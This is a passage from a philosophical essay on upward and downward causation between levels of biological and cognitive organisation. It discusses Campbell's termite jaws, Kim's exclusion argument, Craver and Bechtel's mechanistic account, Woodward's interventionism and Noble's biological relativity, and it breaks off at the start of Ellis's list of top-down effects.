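# Upward and downward causation in cognitive systems, and conflicts between the values of different levels

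## Levels, agents and the two directions of causation

Upward and downward causation are the two directions in which influence may run between a whole and its parts. A human body consists of organs, an organ consists of cells, and a person belongs to a household, a firm and a country. Upward causation is the influence of the parts on the state or behaviour of the whole. For example, an inflamed appendix can make a person too ill to get out of bed. Downward causation is the influence of the whole, or of its organisation, on the state or behaviour of its parts. When someone takes up running, for example, the muscle cells in their legs contain more mitochondria after some months. Mitochondria are the structures that supply a cell with usable energy.

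Hardly anyone disputes the upward direction. The downward one has a worse reputation. Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, takes it to imply that higher-level entities or processes have a genuine causal influence on lower-level ones, and notes that opposition is widespread even among theorists who are not strict reductionists. (A strict reductionist believes that the behaviour of the parts completely determines the behaviour of the whole.)

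The dispute has a practical side. A firm may stay in business by keeping to a delivery date that wears out its staff. A person may keep to a standard of work that earns them a good reputation but damages their heart. In both cases, the commitment has value for the whole, in that it helps the whole keep going, but it harms the parts. Whether such conflicts are real depends on what counts as a level and which things at each level have anything at stake.

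### Four senses of "level"

In *Levels*, Craver shows that the word "level" means little by itself. He uses examples like an American high-school senior being at a higher level than a junior, and a cell being at a higher level than a molecule. He asks three questions about any use of the word: what kinds of things the speaker is ranking, what puts two of them at different levels, and what puts two of them at the same level.

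If the ranking is by composition, the higher thing has the lower things as its parts. Craver narrows this to working parts, meaning parts that make a difference to what the whole does. Suppose Eric plays pool for a championship team. His hair is part of him and he is part of the team, yet nobody would count his hair as part of the team. The hair is excluded because it contributes nothing to the team's activity, whereas the contraction of an arm muscle contributes to Eric's shot, and the shot contributes to the victory. Oddly, composition gives almost no answer to the third question. A liver cell in one animal and a kidney in another are not related as part and whole, and little more can be said about their relative levels. Levels of composition are local, in that they order the things inside one system but do not divide all of nature into layers.

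Ranking things by size gives different levels. A puffin and a porcupine are at roughly the same level, and a five-millimetre louse is far below the thirteen-metre grey whale that carries it, though the louse is not part of the whale. One can also rank processes by timescale, since an ion channel in a nerve cell opens within milliseconds and a career takes decades. Craver points out that causation between things of different sizes is not mysterious. For example, lice attach themselves to whales, and planets pull molecules into their atmospheres.

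An army is the clearest example of levels as ranks in a control system. A colonel gives orders to a corporal, but the corporal is not part of the colonel. Inside the body, rank is easier to confuse with composition. The brain's control of heart rate is "top-down" in the sense of rank, but the brain and heart are both organs, so they are at the same level of composition.

Finally, there are levels of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, which procedure it follows, and what hardware carries out the procedure. All three concern the same system as a whole. Craver finds it awkward at best to say that the procedure causes the computation, because the two are not separate things that causation could connect.

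Conflicts between a whole and its members arise between levels in the compositional sense, in which a level is a layer of organisation whose units consist of the units of the layer below. "Level" has that sense from here on. Influence between levels is also hardest to understand in this sense. Craver recalls an old cookbook that explained microwave ovens by saying that the excited molecules rub together and heat the soup by friction. This explanation mistakenly treats the heat as a product of the molecules' motion, when the soup's heat consists in that motion. Similarly, the beating of a heart consists in the coordinated movements of its chambers. Philosophers call this relation constitution. It is not causal, because the organised activity of the parts makes up the activity of the whole, at the same time and in the same place. A single part only contributes to the activity of the whole.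 For example, one kidney contributes to the body's water balance, but the balance can change while that kidney goes on as before.

### Agents, viability and precariousness

Only some of the things at a given level are agents. An agent, in a minimal sense suited to biology, is a system that regulates its exchange with its surroundings in ways that affect whether it continues to exist. A bacterium is an agent because it swims towards sugar and away from acid, which helps it survive. A thermostat is not an agent, because it regulates a room's temperature but is not harmed when it does so badly. A candle flame is not an agent either, because it depends on air and wax but does not adjust when either runs short.

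A system's viability is the set of conditions under which it can keep itself going. For a human body, these include a core temperature within a few degrees of 37 °C and a steady supply of oxygen. The conditions interact, so a fever that a rested and well-fed adult survives may kill someone who is already dehydrated.

A process is precarious if it stops unless the system it belongs to keeps sustaining it. A heartbeat is precarious, unlike the hardness of a pebble, because the heart muscle needs blood that the heart itself has to pump. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) trace the underlying idea to Immanuel Kant, who described an organism as a thing whose parts produce one another and so produce the whole, each part existing by means of the rest. Kant's description includes both upward and downward dependence.

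Theorists disagree about whether a cell is an agent, and part of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. A bacterium easily meets the thin definition. Critics object that "agent" ordinarily implies someone who acts for reasons, or at least represents a goal, and that receptors and chemical signals completely explain a bacterium's movements. On this view, calling a cell an agent is a metaphor, and a risky one, because it implies wants and purposes that nobody has shown to exist. Defenders can answer that the thin definition doesn't mention reasons or awareness, and that a cell still regulates itself even if chemistry explains how.

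Cells inside a body are also hard to classify as agents. The body keeps a liver cell warm, feeds it and removes its waste, so much of the regulation the cell depends on happens outside it. Many animal cells destroy themselves when signals from their neighbours cease, which is strange behaviour for an agent if agency aims at continuation. Yet the liver cell still pumps its own ions, repairs its own DNA and adjusts its chemistry to what the blood brings. *Life and the Homeostatic Organization View of Biological Phenomena* goes further and describes an organism's components as exchanging and processing information at each level, in a way that keeps the organism stable. It seems best to treat agency in such cases as a matter of degree. The question matters because if cells have no interests of their own, drinkers who destroy their livers harm themselves but do not also wrong their cells.

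### Campbell's definition and the termite's jaws

The standard definition of downward causation comes from the American social psychologist Donald Campbell (1974), in *‘Downward Causation’ in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems*. Campbell divided nature into a hierarchy of molecules, cells, tissues, organs, organisms, populations, species and ecosystems. He stated a principle, reproduced in Martínez and Moya's *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation* (2011), that where natural selection operates through life and death at a higher level, the laws of the higher-level system of selection "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances". He also made the broader claim that the higher levels restrain all lower-level processes, which "act in conformity to the laws of the higher levels".

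The phrase "in part" is important. Campbell was a physicalist who elsewhere accepted only "a kind of 'downward causation'", and only where natural selection operates. In his view, the laws of biology and psychology are compatible with those of physics and chemistry but cannot be derived from them. So the higher level affects which proteins occur and where, but not how a protein folds.

Campbell's example, which Martínez and Moya go through step by step, is the jaw of a worker termite or ant. The hinge and muscle attachments fit Archimedes' law of the lever, because they are placed where the jaw can apply the greatest force at a given distance from the joint. The chemistry of proteins does not favour good leverage over bad, but insects with better levers did better, and the DNA behind those levers became more common. Explaining why these proteins lie in these places, and why the DNA has the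 sequence it has, therefore requires the law of the lever, which applies to whole jaws on whole animals. The immediate production of any one jaw runs the other way, from DNA to protein to jaw, which is upward causation in Campbell's scheme.

According to Martínez and Moya, causation within one generation runs only upward, as genes build bodies. Downward causation becomes visible over two or more generations, because some bodies leave offspring and others do not, and this changes which genes are there to build the next bodies. Over many generations the effect accumulates and narrows the range of variants likely to arise. Martínez and Moya therefore do not treat the two directions as separate kinds of causal action.

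With soldier termites, the same reasoning applies one level up, to the colony rather than the animal. Thorne, in *Termite-Termite Interactions*, describes soldiers with hardened heads and jaws that can crush, pierce or slash an attacker, and reports that workers feed them. Professional Pest Manager's *Termite Soldiers*, a trade magazine article, adds that soldiers make up between 5 and 20 per cent of a typical colony and cannot feed themselves, so they live on food that workers pass to them from mouth or gut. Jaws that cannot feed their owner make sense only in a colony where others do the feeding. Selection between colonies, which favours those with good defenders, can thus explain the shape of a soldier's jaws.

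How selection came to act on colonies is less settled. Principia Cybernetica, an online encyclopaedia of systems theory, gives an account that draws on Campbell's later work. Each sterile worker would have gained by becoming fertile, but each also gained by keeping her sisters sterile, for example by spreading the queen's fertility-suppressing chemical. Once sterility was reliable, competition between individuals almost ceased, so selection between colonies could dominate and elaborate castes could evolve. Because this account involves infertile daughters and drone eggs, it fits ants and bees better than termites. In termites, according to Professional Pest Manager, sterile soldiers came first. Thorne, Breisch and Muscedere (2003), in *Evolution of eusociality and the soldier caste in termites*, point to competition within the species and to accelerated inheritance, in which offspring take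 over a nest and its breeding places early. The soldier caste may therefore have evolved partly because it benefited individual heirs, in addition to benefiting the colony.

The soldier partly illustrates the conflict between levels. What benefits the colony has left the soldier unable to stay viable alone, so its life is precarious in the exact sense given above. But a well-fed soldier in a thriving colony is not obviously worse off than a worker, and its dependence harms it only if the colony stops feeding it.

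Other writers have loosened Campbell's definition so that it no longer requires natural selection. In Principia Cybernetica's *Downward Causation*, Francis Heylighen says that the whole and its parts each partly constrain the other. His example is a snow crystal. The properties of water molecules fix its six-fold symmetry but not which of countless symmetrical shapes it will take. Once a shape has formed, the molecules can occupy only the places it allows. A constraint in this sense is a relatively stable condition that limits what a process can do without being used up by it. The crystal is a weaker case than the termite, however. A sceptic can say that its neighbours hold each molecule in place, and that "the shape" is a name for the molecules' arrangement. The termite's jaw can't be redescribed as easily, because its form depends on which colonies survived.

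### Sperry on acquired values

Information Philosopher's *Downward Causation* dates the idea to the neurobiologist Roger Sperry in 1965 and the phrase to Campbell in 1974. It also recounts Sperry's favourite example, a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel carries its atoms along a path that depends on the roundness of the whole, whatever else each atom may be doing.

Sperry later made a much broader claim than the one about wheels. The economist Hodgson, in *Downward Causation*, quotes it from a 1991 paper: the values that people acquire from their culture or in other ways "have power to downwardly control" their more immediate, inborn humane impulses. On this view, loyalty to a cause can override an unlearned reluctance to hurt people. Hodgson calls this stronger than Campbell's version, and it is stronger in more than one way. Sperry's mechanism acts within a lifetime on the person who holds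 the value, whereas Campbell's takes generations and changes parts that belong to descendants. The cause in Sperry's version is also something a person has learned to care about, rather than a difference in survival.

Campbell's claim also comes with a mechanism that anyone can check, differential reproduction. Sperry's sentence gives no mechanism, so anyone who defends it still has a lot to explain. Sperry did say that higher-level phenomena exert their control without disrupting the causal relations among the components, a limit that Hodgson calls "Sperry's Rule". Nerve cells fire by the same electrochemistry in a fanatic as in anyone else, so if a value makes a difference, it does so through which cells fire and when. Hodgson applies the same limit to society. He argues that mysterious "social forces" do not give people new preferences, and that an explanation has to go through the habits,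 beliefs and aspirations of individuals.

### The strong, medium and weak versions

Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (2000), in *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation*, tried to sort these claims. In the strong version, as Hodgson reports it, a higher-level entity or process directly changes the laws or regularities of the level below. For example, a thought would make ions cross a membrane in a way that chemistry forbids. El-Hani and Queiroz (2005), in *Downward Determination*, add that this version treats the whole as an ordinary cause that acts on its parts from outside, and so requires the two levels to be made of different kinds of substance. Emmeche and colleagues think the strong version conflicts with contemporary science.

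In the medium version of downward causation, the higher level constrains the lower level without changing its laws. Those laws allow the parts to settle into many different states, and the previous state of the whole helps determine which one occurs. Emmeche and colleagues suggest that thoughts may constrain the physiology of the brain in this way.

The weak version uses the mathematics of dynamical systems, which represents each possible state of a system as a point in a space and the system's history as a path through that space. An attractor is a region that nearby paths enter and do not leave. A resting heart that speeds up after a fright and then returns to its usual rhythm behaves like a system with an attractor. On this reading, the higher level is the form of such a pattern. It adds no substance to the parts, and it "governs" them only in the sense that the pattern is stable. Emmeche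 and colleagues find this physically acceptable but doubt that it is a workable description of how mind relates to brain, or a cell to its molecules.

Emmeche and colleagues regard the medium and weak versions as the most promising. El-Hani and Queiroz agree that the classification is useful, but find the border between strong and medium unclear, because some forms of the medium version also treat the higher-level entity as substantial in its own right. They prefer a mixture, in which the whole constrains its parts but consists only of those parts, organised in a certain way. The labels can also mislead because Sperry's claim about values is stronger than Campbell's, but is not "strong" in the sense of Emmeche and colleagues, since Sperry's Rule excludes the interference that a strong version requires.

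### Influence over time and influence at a moment

A claim about downward causation is ambiguous unless it includes the time of the effect. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whose definitions El-Hani and Queiroz quote, starts from a whole W with parts a₁ to aₙ. Each part has some property (aⱼ has Pⱼ, for instance), the parts stand in a certain relation to one another, and because of all this W has a property M at time t. Kim calls downward causation synchronic if W's having M at t causes aⱼ to have Pⱼ at t, and diachronic if it causes aⱼ to have Pⱼ at a later time, t + Δt.

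The synchronic claim looks circular. W has M at t partly because aⱼ has Pⱼ at t, so M would help cause one of its own preconditions. A delay removes the circle but does not answer Kim's exclusion argument, which is that the physical basis of M already causes everything one might credit to M. El-Hani and Queiroz note that defenders of downward causation still often insist on the synchronic kind, because they want to say that a whole shapes its parts while it exists and not merely afterwards. Campbell's termite example requires only the diachronic kind.

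### Several nights before a deadline

An employee works through several nights to finish a report by Friday. The workplace is a level composed of people in their roles. The contract with the client, the division of tasks, the habit of rewarding whoever delivers, and the shared expectation that nobody lets the others down all belong to the workplace as a whole, and together they give the deadline its force. A manager's reminder, by contrast, passes from one person to another, so it does not cross a level of composition even though the manager outranks the employee.

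The person is determined to finish, perhaps because they see themselves as reliable, but they are getting sleepier and their attention lapses. Among the organs, the brain keeps the body awake against its daily rhythm, the pineal gland releases less melatonin under the desk lamp, and blood pressure falls less than it usually does at night. Among the cells, adenosine, a by-product of energy use, builds up in the brain and makes the nerve cells that keep a person awake less active. After several short nights, muscle cells also respond less to insulin.

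In the upward direction, from cell to firm, adenosine accumulates, the person grows drowsy and makes mistakes, and the report may go out late. In the downward direction, the deadline leads the person to stay up and drink coffee, caffeine blocks the receptors on which adenosine acts, and the nerve cells keep firing when they would otherwise have slowed. None of this violates the laws of chemistry, which rules out the strong version of downward causation. The medium version fits rather well, because the resolve to finish helps select among bodily states that were all possible. If the late nights become a routine that re-establishes itself after every weekend, the weak version applies as well.

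Timing matters most in deciding what can be called a cause. A date agreed on Monday can affect the chemistry of a brain cell on Thursday night, through a chain of events that could in principle be traced step by step. But a person's being awake at three in the morning does not cause their brain cells to be in a waking pattern at that same instant, because being awake largely consists in that pattern.

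## Whether a whole can cause changes in its own parts

A deadline, or the resolve to meet it, may come before a change in a brain cell without causing that change. The resolve depends on the state of a brain, and that state seems able to produce the later chemistry on its own. Kim's exclusion argument states this suspicion precisely. Replies to it differ over which premise is false, and some keep the phrase "downward causation" only in a weaker sense.

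### The exclusion argument

Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, aims the argument at emergent properties. An emergent property belongs to a whole and depends on the parts and their arrangement, yet nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of them. His usual example is pain. In its common form the argument has four premises:

1. Supervenience: wholes that are exactly alike in their parts and arrangement are also alike in their higher-level properties. If a pattern of nerve activity comes with pain once, it comes with pain every time.
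2. Distinctness: the higher-level property is not identical with the physical property on which it depends.
3. Causal closure of the physical: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
4. No double causes: physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets reach a man's heart at the same moment.

Suppose that a pain, M, causes a later wish for relief, M\*. The wish depends on a brain state, P\*. Once P\* is present, M\* is present too, whatever happened earlier, so the pain can produce the wish only by producing P\*. Kim notes that people accept this in practice when they take ibuprofen, which relieves a pain by removing the bodily condition behind it. So one higher-level state can cause another only through downward causation, here from M to P\*.

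But M depends on a brain state of its own, P. By closure, P\* has a sufficient physical cause, and P is the obvious candidate. Kim's 2006 version reaches the sufficiency of P without closure. P is sufficient for M, and M is supposed to be sufficient for P\*, so P is sufficient for P\*. Nor can M be an intermediate cause between P and P\*, because M's dependence on P holds at a single moment and is not causal. P\* therefore has one cause too many, and M is the one to reject because P already does everything M was meant to do.

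None of these steps requires M to be mental. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* discusses whether the problem also arises in biology, economics and sociology. If it does, a heartbeat has no effects beyond those of the heart's cells, and the cells have none beyond those of their molecules.

Kim does allow that a mental state can be a cause if it can be given what he calls a functional reduction. Suppose "pain" just means a state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes avoidance. If neuroscientists find the neural state that fits this description in humans, each human pain is an occurrence of that neural state and has all its causal powers. Kim doubts that this works for the way pain feels, but many biological properties look easier to reduce. Being a pump, for instance, is largely a matter of moving fluid.

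### Which premise to give up

In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) treats the problem as a set of claims that cannot all be true. One is that mental properties causally explain events, and anyone who keeps that claim has to give up another.

Few philosophers give up supervenience. Kim considers a view without it, on which two systems could match molecule for molecule even though only one is a live mouse. He objects that we would then have no reason to say that life or pain emerges from one physical condition rather than another.

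Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, rejects the premise that mental properties are distinct from physical ones. He holds that every mental property is a physical property, so the two are never rival causes. This is the tidiest reply, but it may disappoint people who believed in downward causation, because it gives the higher level causal power only as part of the physical level.

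Others reject closure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), Lynne Rudder Baker argues that we should reject closure if it threatens ordinary and scientific explanations that mention minds. Robin Hendry finds signs of downward causation in chemistry. The main evidence for closure is that physicists have explained a great many physical events without ever having to bring in a separate mental cause. This does not prove closure, but an opponent ought to be able to point to a gap in physical explanations that something non-physical fills, and the proposed gaps are contentious.

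The ban on double causes is easier to attack, because its usual defence assumes that M and P are independent. According to that defence, two independent processes would have to converge on the same effect every time anyone acted, which would be an intolerable coincidence. But given supervenience, P never occurs without M, so their occurring together is no more a coincidence than a square's having both four sides and four corners. Kim's remaining worry is that M is redundant because it adds nothing to what P does.

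One can also deny that same-level causation entails downward causation. *Does same-level causation entail downward causation?* argues that, for some properties in the special sciences, causation forwards in time does not conflict with determination by lower-level properties. If so, M\* can depend on P\* and still be caused by M.

### Causes within a level, plus constitution

Without rejecting any of Kim's premises, Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, assume that higher-level causes exist but argue that no causation runs between a mechanism and its components in either direction. Most theories of causation require cause and effect to be distinct, and they quote David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause one to speak its first half. Causation is also usually one-way. The sun's height fixes the length of a shadow, but changing the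 shadow's length doesn't move the sun. The dependence between a mechanism and its parts runs both ways, since a change in the whole is a change in at least some of the parts. Craver and Bechtel admit that these arguments aren't decisive, and that someone could broaden the concept of causation to include the relation between a mechanism and its parts.

Craver and Bechtel propose that apparent top-down causation is really a mechanistically mediated effect, which combines constitution between levels with causation within a level. In their best example, a man called Hal starts a game of tennis, and his muscle cells soon take in and use more glucose because he started to play. A state of the whole person seems to have changed the chemistry of his cells.

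Craver and Bechtel break the episode into steps. Hal's playing consists partly in activity at the junctions between his nerves and muscles. The change from standing to playing therefore includes a change at those junctions, and nothing has to pass down from Hal to them. Nerve signals then make the muscle cells split ATP, the molecule that carries their usable energy, into ADP, and this powers the contraction. The extra ADP can accept phosphate from a molecule that forms late in the series of reactions that breaks glucose down. Those late reactions speed up, which lets the earlier ones proceed, until a new glucose molecule takes a phosphate from another ATP and enters the series. Every causal step links one component to another, and the only relation between levels is that activity at the junctions partly makes up Hal's playing.

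In another of their examples, hot dogs reach the street corner because a man called Ignatius pushes the cart. The hot dogs are only carried along, whereas Hal's muscles are organised so that their chemistry changes with what he does. The same analysis applies to upward causation. When a general has a heart attack, her heart stops delivering oxygen and her tissues fail. That tissue failure is her death, not a separate event that causes it.

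On this account, "Because Hal started to play" is still a good explanation, but it doesn't name a cause at one level and an effect at another. The account covers only mechanistic levels, and this limit matters for values. Craver and Bechtel consider Charles Foster Kane, the newspaper owner in *Citizen Kane*, whose boyhood loss of his mother and his sled left a lasting memory. They sketch how the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in forming memories, might have stored it. Someone who thinks that no mechanism could explain what the memory means will reject the sketch, but must then also deny that the meaning is at a higher mechanistic level than the neurons. Similarly, anyone who says that a person's ideals act on their body must either accept that a mechanism could explain those ideals or deny that they are at a higher mechanistic level.

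### Amin's objection from constraints

Craver and Bechtel's argument depends on how much one requires of a cause, and Amin argues in *The Philosopher's Error*, a 2024 conference paper, that they require too much. Amin borrows an account of causal constraints from the philosopher Lauren Ross. A riverbank does not start the river flowing, but moving the bank changes the river's course, and Ross counts that as causation. In her account, a constraining cause is a relatively stable limit on a process, lies outside that process, and shapes the effect without triggering it.

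Amin then points out that constraining causes and constitution share several features. Both hold while the process is going on, both allow influence in two directions, and neither relates things as clearly separate as a match and the fire it lights. If constraints are causes despite having these features, Craver and Bechtel cannot use the same features to show that the relation between a whole and its parts is not causal.

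Amin's example is the structural connectome, the network of fibres that links the regions of the brain. Weninger and colleagues calculated the least energy a brain would need to move from one pattern of activity to another. They compared a model of the real wiring with a model in which they had shuffled the connections but preserved features such as the spread of connection strengths. The transitions took less energy with the real wiring, especially those into statistically rare patterns. Amin concludes that the connectome, as a higher-level structure, influences the lower-level mechanisms that produce the patterns.

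The objection shows that triggers are not the only causes, but it is less convincing as an example of a whole acting on its own parts. If a constraint must lie outside the process it limits, the process is not part of the constraint, and Craver and Bechtel can accept the influence as ordinary causation. It is also not obvious that the wiring is at a higher level than the activity, since fibres carry signals between regions and a pattern of activation across those regions is a state of the same brain. Amin needs an example of something that limits its own parts, and the connectome is not clearly one.

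### What an intervention shows

Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends downward causation with an interventionist account of causation, which is based on experiments. On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would be followed by a regular change in Y, or in the probability of Y. An intervention is a change to X that could affect Y only through X. For example, an experimenter testing whether coffee keeps people awake should not give it to a group that sleeps next to a busy road, because the noise alone could keep them awake. The experimenter must control who drinks coffee and ensure that this is not linked to other causes of wakefulness that don't act through the coffee. The causation is downward when X passes this test and is at a higher level than Y.

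Only variables, meaning features that can take different values, can be causes or effects in this sense. A membrane and a protein inside it are things, not variables, so neither can cause the other. Woodward agrees with Craver and Bechtel that wholes do not cause their parts. He thinks critics have picked the wrong examples, and that scientists who speak of top-down causation usually mean that a variable describing a larger system affects a variable describing something smaller.

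Such a claim also requires the higher-level variable to have the same effect however the lower level realises it. A gas can be at 300 kelvin with its molecules in countless arrangements. Heating it in a sealed tank raises the pressure by the same amount whichever arrangement results, so temperature qualifies as a cause of pressure. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* gives a simplified example, taken from Spirtes and Scheines, in which total cholesterol does not meet this condition. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol prevents it, so raising the total by 20 units may do harm or good, depending on which kind went up.

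Woodward states the general requirement as conditional causal independence. Let U be a higher-level variable, L the lower-level details that realise it, and E an effect. Both U and L make a difference to E. But once an intervention has set U to the value u, any further change in L that leaves U at u makes no difference to E:

E(U = u, L = l₁) = E(U = u, L = l₂), for all l₁ and l₂ that realise u.

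The pressure of a gas depends on its molecules' speeds, but at a given temperature, which molecule has which speed hardly matters. This requirement is stronger than the familiar point that different arrangements can realise the same higher-level state, because the arrangements must also have the same effects.

In *Downward Causation Defended* (2021), Woodward argues that exclusion worries disappear once one understands interventions properly. In effect, he denies that causes at different levels compete. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet card, the card's being scarlet is enough to make it peck. But the card's being red is also a cause, and a more informative one to mention, because a crimson card would have worked too.

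### Membrane voltage and ion channels

Woodward's main biological example is the nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The membrane contains ion channels, proteins that open to let particular ions through. When the voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open, sodium flows in and the voltage rises further. Potassium channels open a little later, potassium flows out and the voltage falls again. In *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation*, Noble, Tasaki and colleagues (2019) use this loop, the Hodgkin cycle, to illustrate causation that runs down from the cell's voltage to its channels and up from the channels to the voltage.

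Experimenters can separate the two halves of the loop. In a voltage clamp, an electronic circuit supplies whatever current is needed to hold V at a chosen value. The channels still respond to V, but their opening can no longer change it. If the experimenter steps V from −70 to 0 millivolts, the sodium channels open within about a millisecond. This is close to a textbook intervention on a higher-level variable. Experimenters can also alter the channels while the clamp holds V steady, for example by blocking the sodium channels with tetrodotoxin.

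Woodward answers the objection that a whole and its parts are not distinct enough for causation with a condition he calls independent fixability. Variables meet it if one could in principle set each to any of its values while setting the others to any of theirs. Voltage and channel conductance meet this condition. The position of a wheel and the positions of all its atoms do not, since nobody can move the wheel and leave every atom where it was. So Sperry's rolling wheel is not a case of downward causation by this standard, although he meant it to illustrate the idea.

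Amin reports that Woodward also notes a very short delay between a change in V and the response of the channels. The cause therefore comes before its effect, so the claim avoids the circularity Kim describes.

A sceptic can reply that a channel responds to the local electric field, which is produced by charged ions on either side of the membrane. The voltage "of the whole membrane" then matters only insofar as it is uniform, which it isn't along a nerve fibre carrying a signal. Craver and Bechtel would describe this as charges acting on a protein, within one level. Woodward can accept the physics and reply that many distributions of ions produce the same local voltage, and that the channel opens with approximately the same probability under each. A list of every ion's position would therefore include a great deal that makes no difference to the channel. The example gives V a real place in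 the causal explanation, but it doesn't show that the cell exerts a force beyond those of its ions.

### Can anyone intervene on the whole alone?

Baumgartner based an objection on Woodward's definition of an intervention. Let M₁ be a decision, P₁ the brain state on which it supervenes, and P₂ the bodily movement that follows. An intervention on M₁ must have no link with any cause of P₂ that acts by a route bypassing M₁. But P₁ is such a cause, and nobody can change the decision without changing the brain state it depends on. So no intervention on M₁ with respect to P₂ is possible, and by Woodward's original definition M₁ does not cause P₂. The same reasoning applies to any whole whose state supervenes on its parts. Baumgartner observes that the argument has weaker premises than Kim's.

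Leaving P₁ out of the causal model does not help. If experimenters could ignore a cause by omitting it, they would also have to accept false claims in ordinary cases. For example, if they left smoking out of a model, they would have to accept that yellowed fingers cause lung cancer.

Woodward replied in 2011 by revising the definition of an intervention so that an intervention on X may also change whatever X supervenes on. A test of X no longer has to hold that base constant. He argues that this matches good practice. Researchers don't keep both kinds of cholesterol fixed when they study the effect of total cholesterol, and they don't doubt that a drug works just because they can't give it while holding its chemistry fixed. Under the revised definition, the decision can cause the movement.

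Baumgartner finds the reply weak. Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds, and a researcher testing a drug assumes that the drug works through its chemistry. The higher-level variable in these cases cannot confound the experiment, because it is not a separate cause. Defenders of irreducible mental causation say that the mind is a separate cause, so they cannot assume that it won't confound an experiment.

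He also compares two causal diagrams. In one, both the decision and the brain state cause the next physical event. In the other, only the brain state does. No possible experiment can distinguish the diagrams, because that would require changing the decision while holding the brain state fixed. Yet Woodward's revised definition always selects the first diagram. Woodward answers that if no manipulation distinguishes the diagrams, they represent the same causal facts. Baumgartner replies that choosing between them is then a convention about how to draw diagrams, and one could equally choose to draw as few arrows as possible.

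Baumgartner seems right that experiments alone cannot establish causal power independent of the physical base. But the examples of Hal's tennis and the membrane don't require such power. A biologist who thinks a cell's voltage is nothing over and above its separated charges can consistently use the revised definition, for the same reason a drug researcher can. The objection counts only against the stronger view that a higher level makes a causal contribution that its physical base does not.

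### States defined by their effects

Woodward's requirements also rule out some higher-level causes that many philosophers want to keep, including mental states as functionalists define them. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain role between causes and effects. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that properties defined by such roles fail both independent fixability and conditional causal independence.

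If being in pain means being in some state that typically causes avoidance, then pain and avoidance are not fully separate variables, and pain seems too closely tied to its typical effects to cause them. Kim's functional reduction seemed to escape this problem by identifying pain with the neural state that plays the role. Rellihan distinguishes that neural state, which he calls the core realiser, from the total realiser, which also includes the surrounding facts that give the state its role. The neural state by itself can cause avoidance, but it doesn't follow that having a state with that role can.

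Conditional independence fails for a different reason. Very different physical states may play the role of pain in different creatures, or in the same creature at different times. These states share the effects mentioned in the definition of pain, but they may differ in their other effects. To predict what will happen, someone who knows that a creature is in pain may therefore also need to know which state realises the pain. Temperature and redness do not have these problems, and Rellihan thinks only functional properties do.

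This matters for explanations that mention habits and values. Suppose "workaholic" means only "someone who regularly works late". Then saying that a woman works late because she is a workaholic adds nothing, and it makes no sense to talk of changing her workaholism without changing her hours. If the word instead refers to a learned link between an unfinished task and a feeling of dread, an experimenter could try to weaken that link and see whether her hours change. The second explanation has the advantage that such a test could show it to be false.

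### Which level comes first

Kim's argument gives priority to physics. On that view, an explanation in terms of voltages or deadlines may be convenient, but the physical base produces the effects. Noble and colleagues disagree. They defend biological relativity, the principle that we should not assume any level of causation is privileged before doing the relevant experiments.

Noble and colleagues base the principle on the mathematics of models. Differential equations describe how molecules, channels or cells change from moment to moment, which they count as upward causation. But the equations have no definite solution without initial conditions (the starting values) and boundary conditions (the influences from outside the modelled process). Higher levels set many of these conditions, and this is downward causation. It fits the medium version because the molecules' laws stay the same. Causation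 therefore runs in both directions but takes a different form in each.

Noble and colleagues give the example of an athlete who decides to train for hours a day. The training changes which genes are active in his muscles and heart. Athletes have lower resting heart rates partly because small RNA molecules reduce the activity of a gene for a channel in the heart's pacemaker cells. This can reduce one of the currents that drive the heartbeat by up to half. Noble and colleagues also show a pair of identical twins, one a distance runner and the other a weightlifter, whose bodies developed very differently. The difference is hard to attribute to genes alone, but it is not evidence against the physics-first view, because training is itself a physical process.

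Identifying downward causation with boundary conditions has a weakness, which Noble and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some boundary conditions come from random molecular motion rather than higher-level organisation. Others depend on how much the modeller chooses to include. When Denis Noble and Dario DiFrancesco extended a model of the heart's electrical activity to include changing potassium concentrations, they also had to model sodium, then calcium, then the stores that release calcium inside the cell. Quantities that had been fixed conditions became variables in the equations. A defender of physics first can argue that a complete model would turn every boundary condition into a variable. Biological relativity is therefore most secure as advice to researchers not to decide in advance which level will explain a result, and it does not refute the exclusion argument.

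Noble has since qualified his claim that all levels are causally equal. With the cosmologist George Ellis, he argues that when conscious organisms make rational choices, meaning and values have causal priority. They appeal to Darwin's distinction between natural selection and artificial selection by breeders. A pigeon fancier who wants birds with larger tails chooses which birds mate, and after enough generations the birds' genes differ because of what the fancier wanted.

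This seems right about the direction of many explanations. If the client cancels the report, the employee goes to bed, and their brain chemistry changes as a result. If a few ions in their brain had been in different places but the resolve had stayed the same, they would probably have kept working, which is roughly what conditional independence requires. But it doesn't follow that the resolve has priority in general. Adenosine builds up regardless of what the employee values, and by the fourth night it may change what they are willing to do for the deadline.

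## How higher-level states steer lower-level parts

If a resolve to finish a report affects a brain cell, it must do so by some route. Theorists have suggested that a whole limits what its parts can do, sets their targets, gives them something to estimate, reshapes their options, or sends them predictions. In all these accounts the parts also influence the whole, which makes it easy to mistake feedback for downward causation. Downward causation requires that a state of the whole makes a difference to its parts, whereas feedback requires only that the effects of a process return to influence it. Feedback can therefore happen within one level, as when two people in a quarrel each get louder because the other does.

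### Constraints from above

The broadest account comes from George Ellis, in *Top-down causation and emergence*. In his view the lower levels do the physical work, and a higher level influences them by setting the context in which they do it. He distinguishes five classes of top-down effect:

1. Algorithmic: a system's structure and starting conditions determine the outcome. The program loaded into a computer determines which transistors switch, though the transistors obey the same physics under any program.
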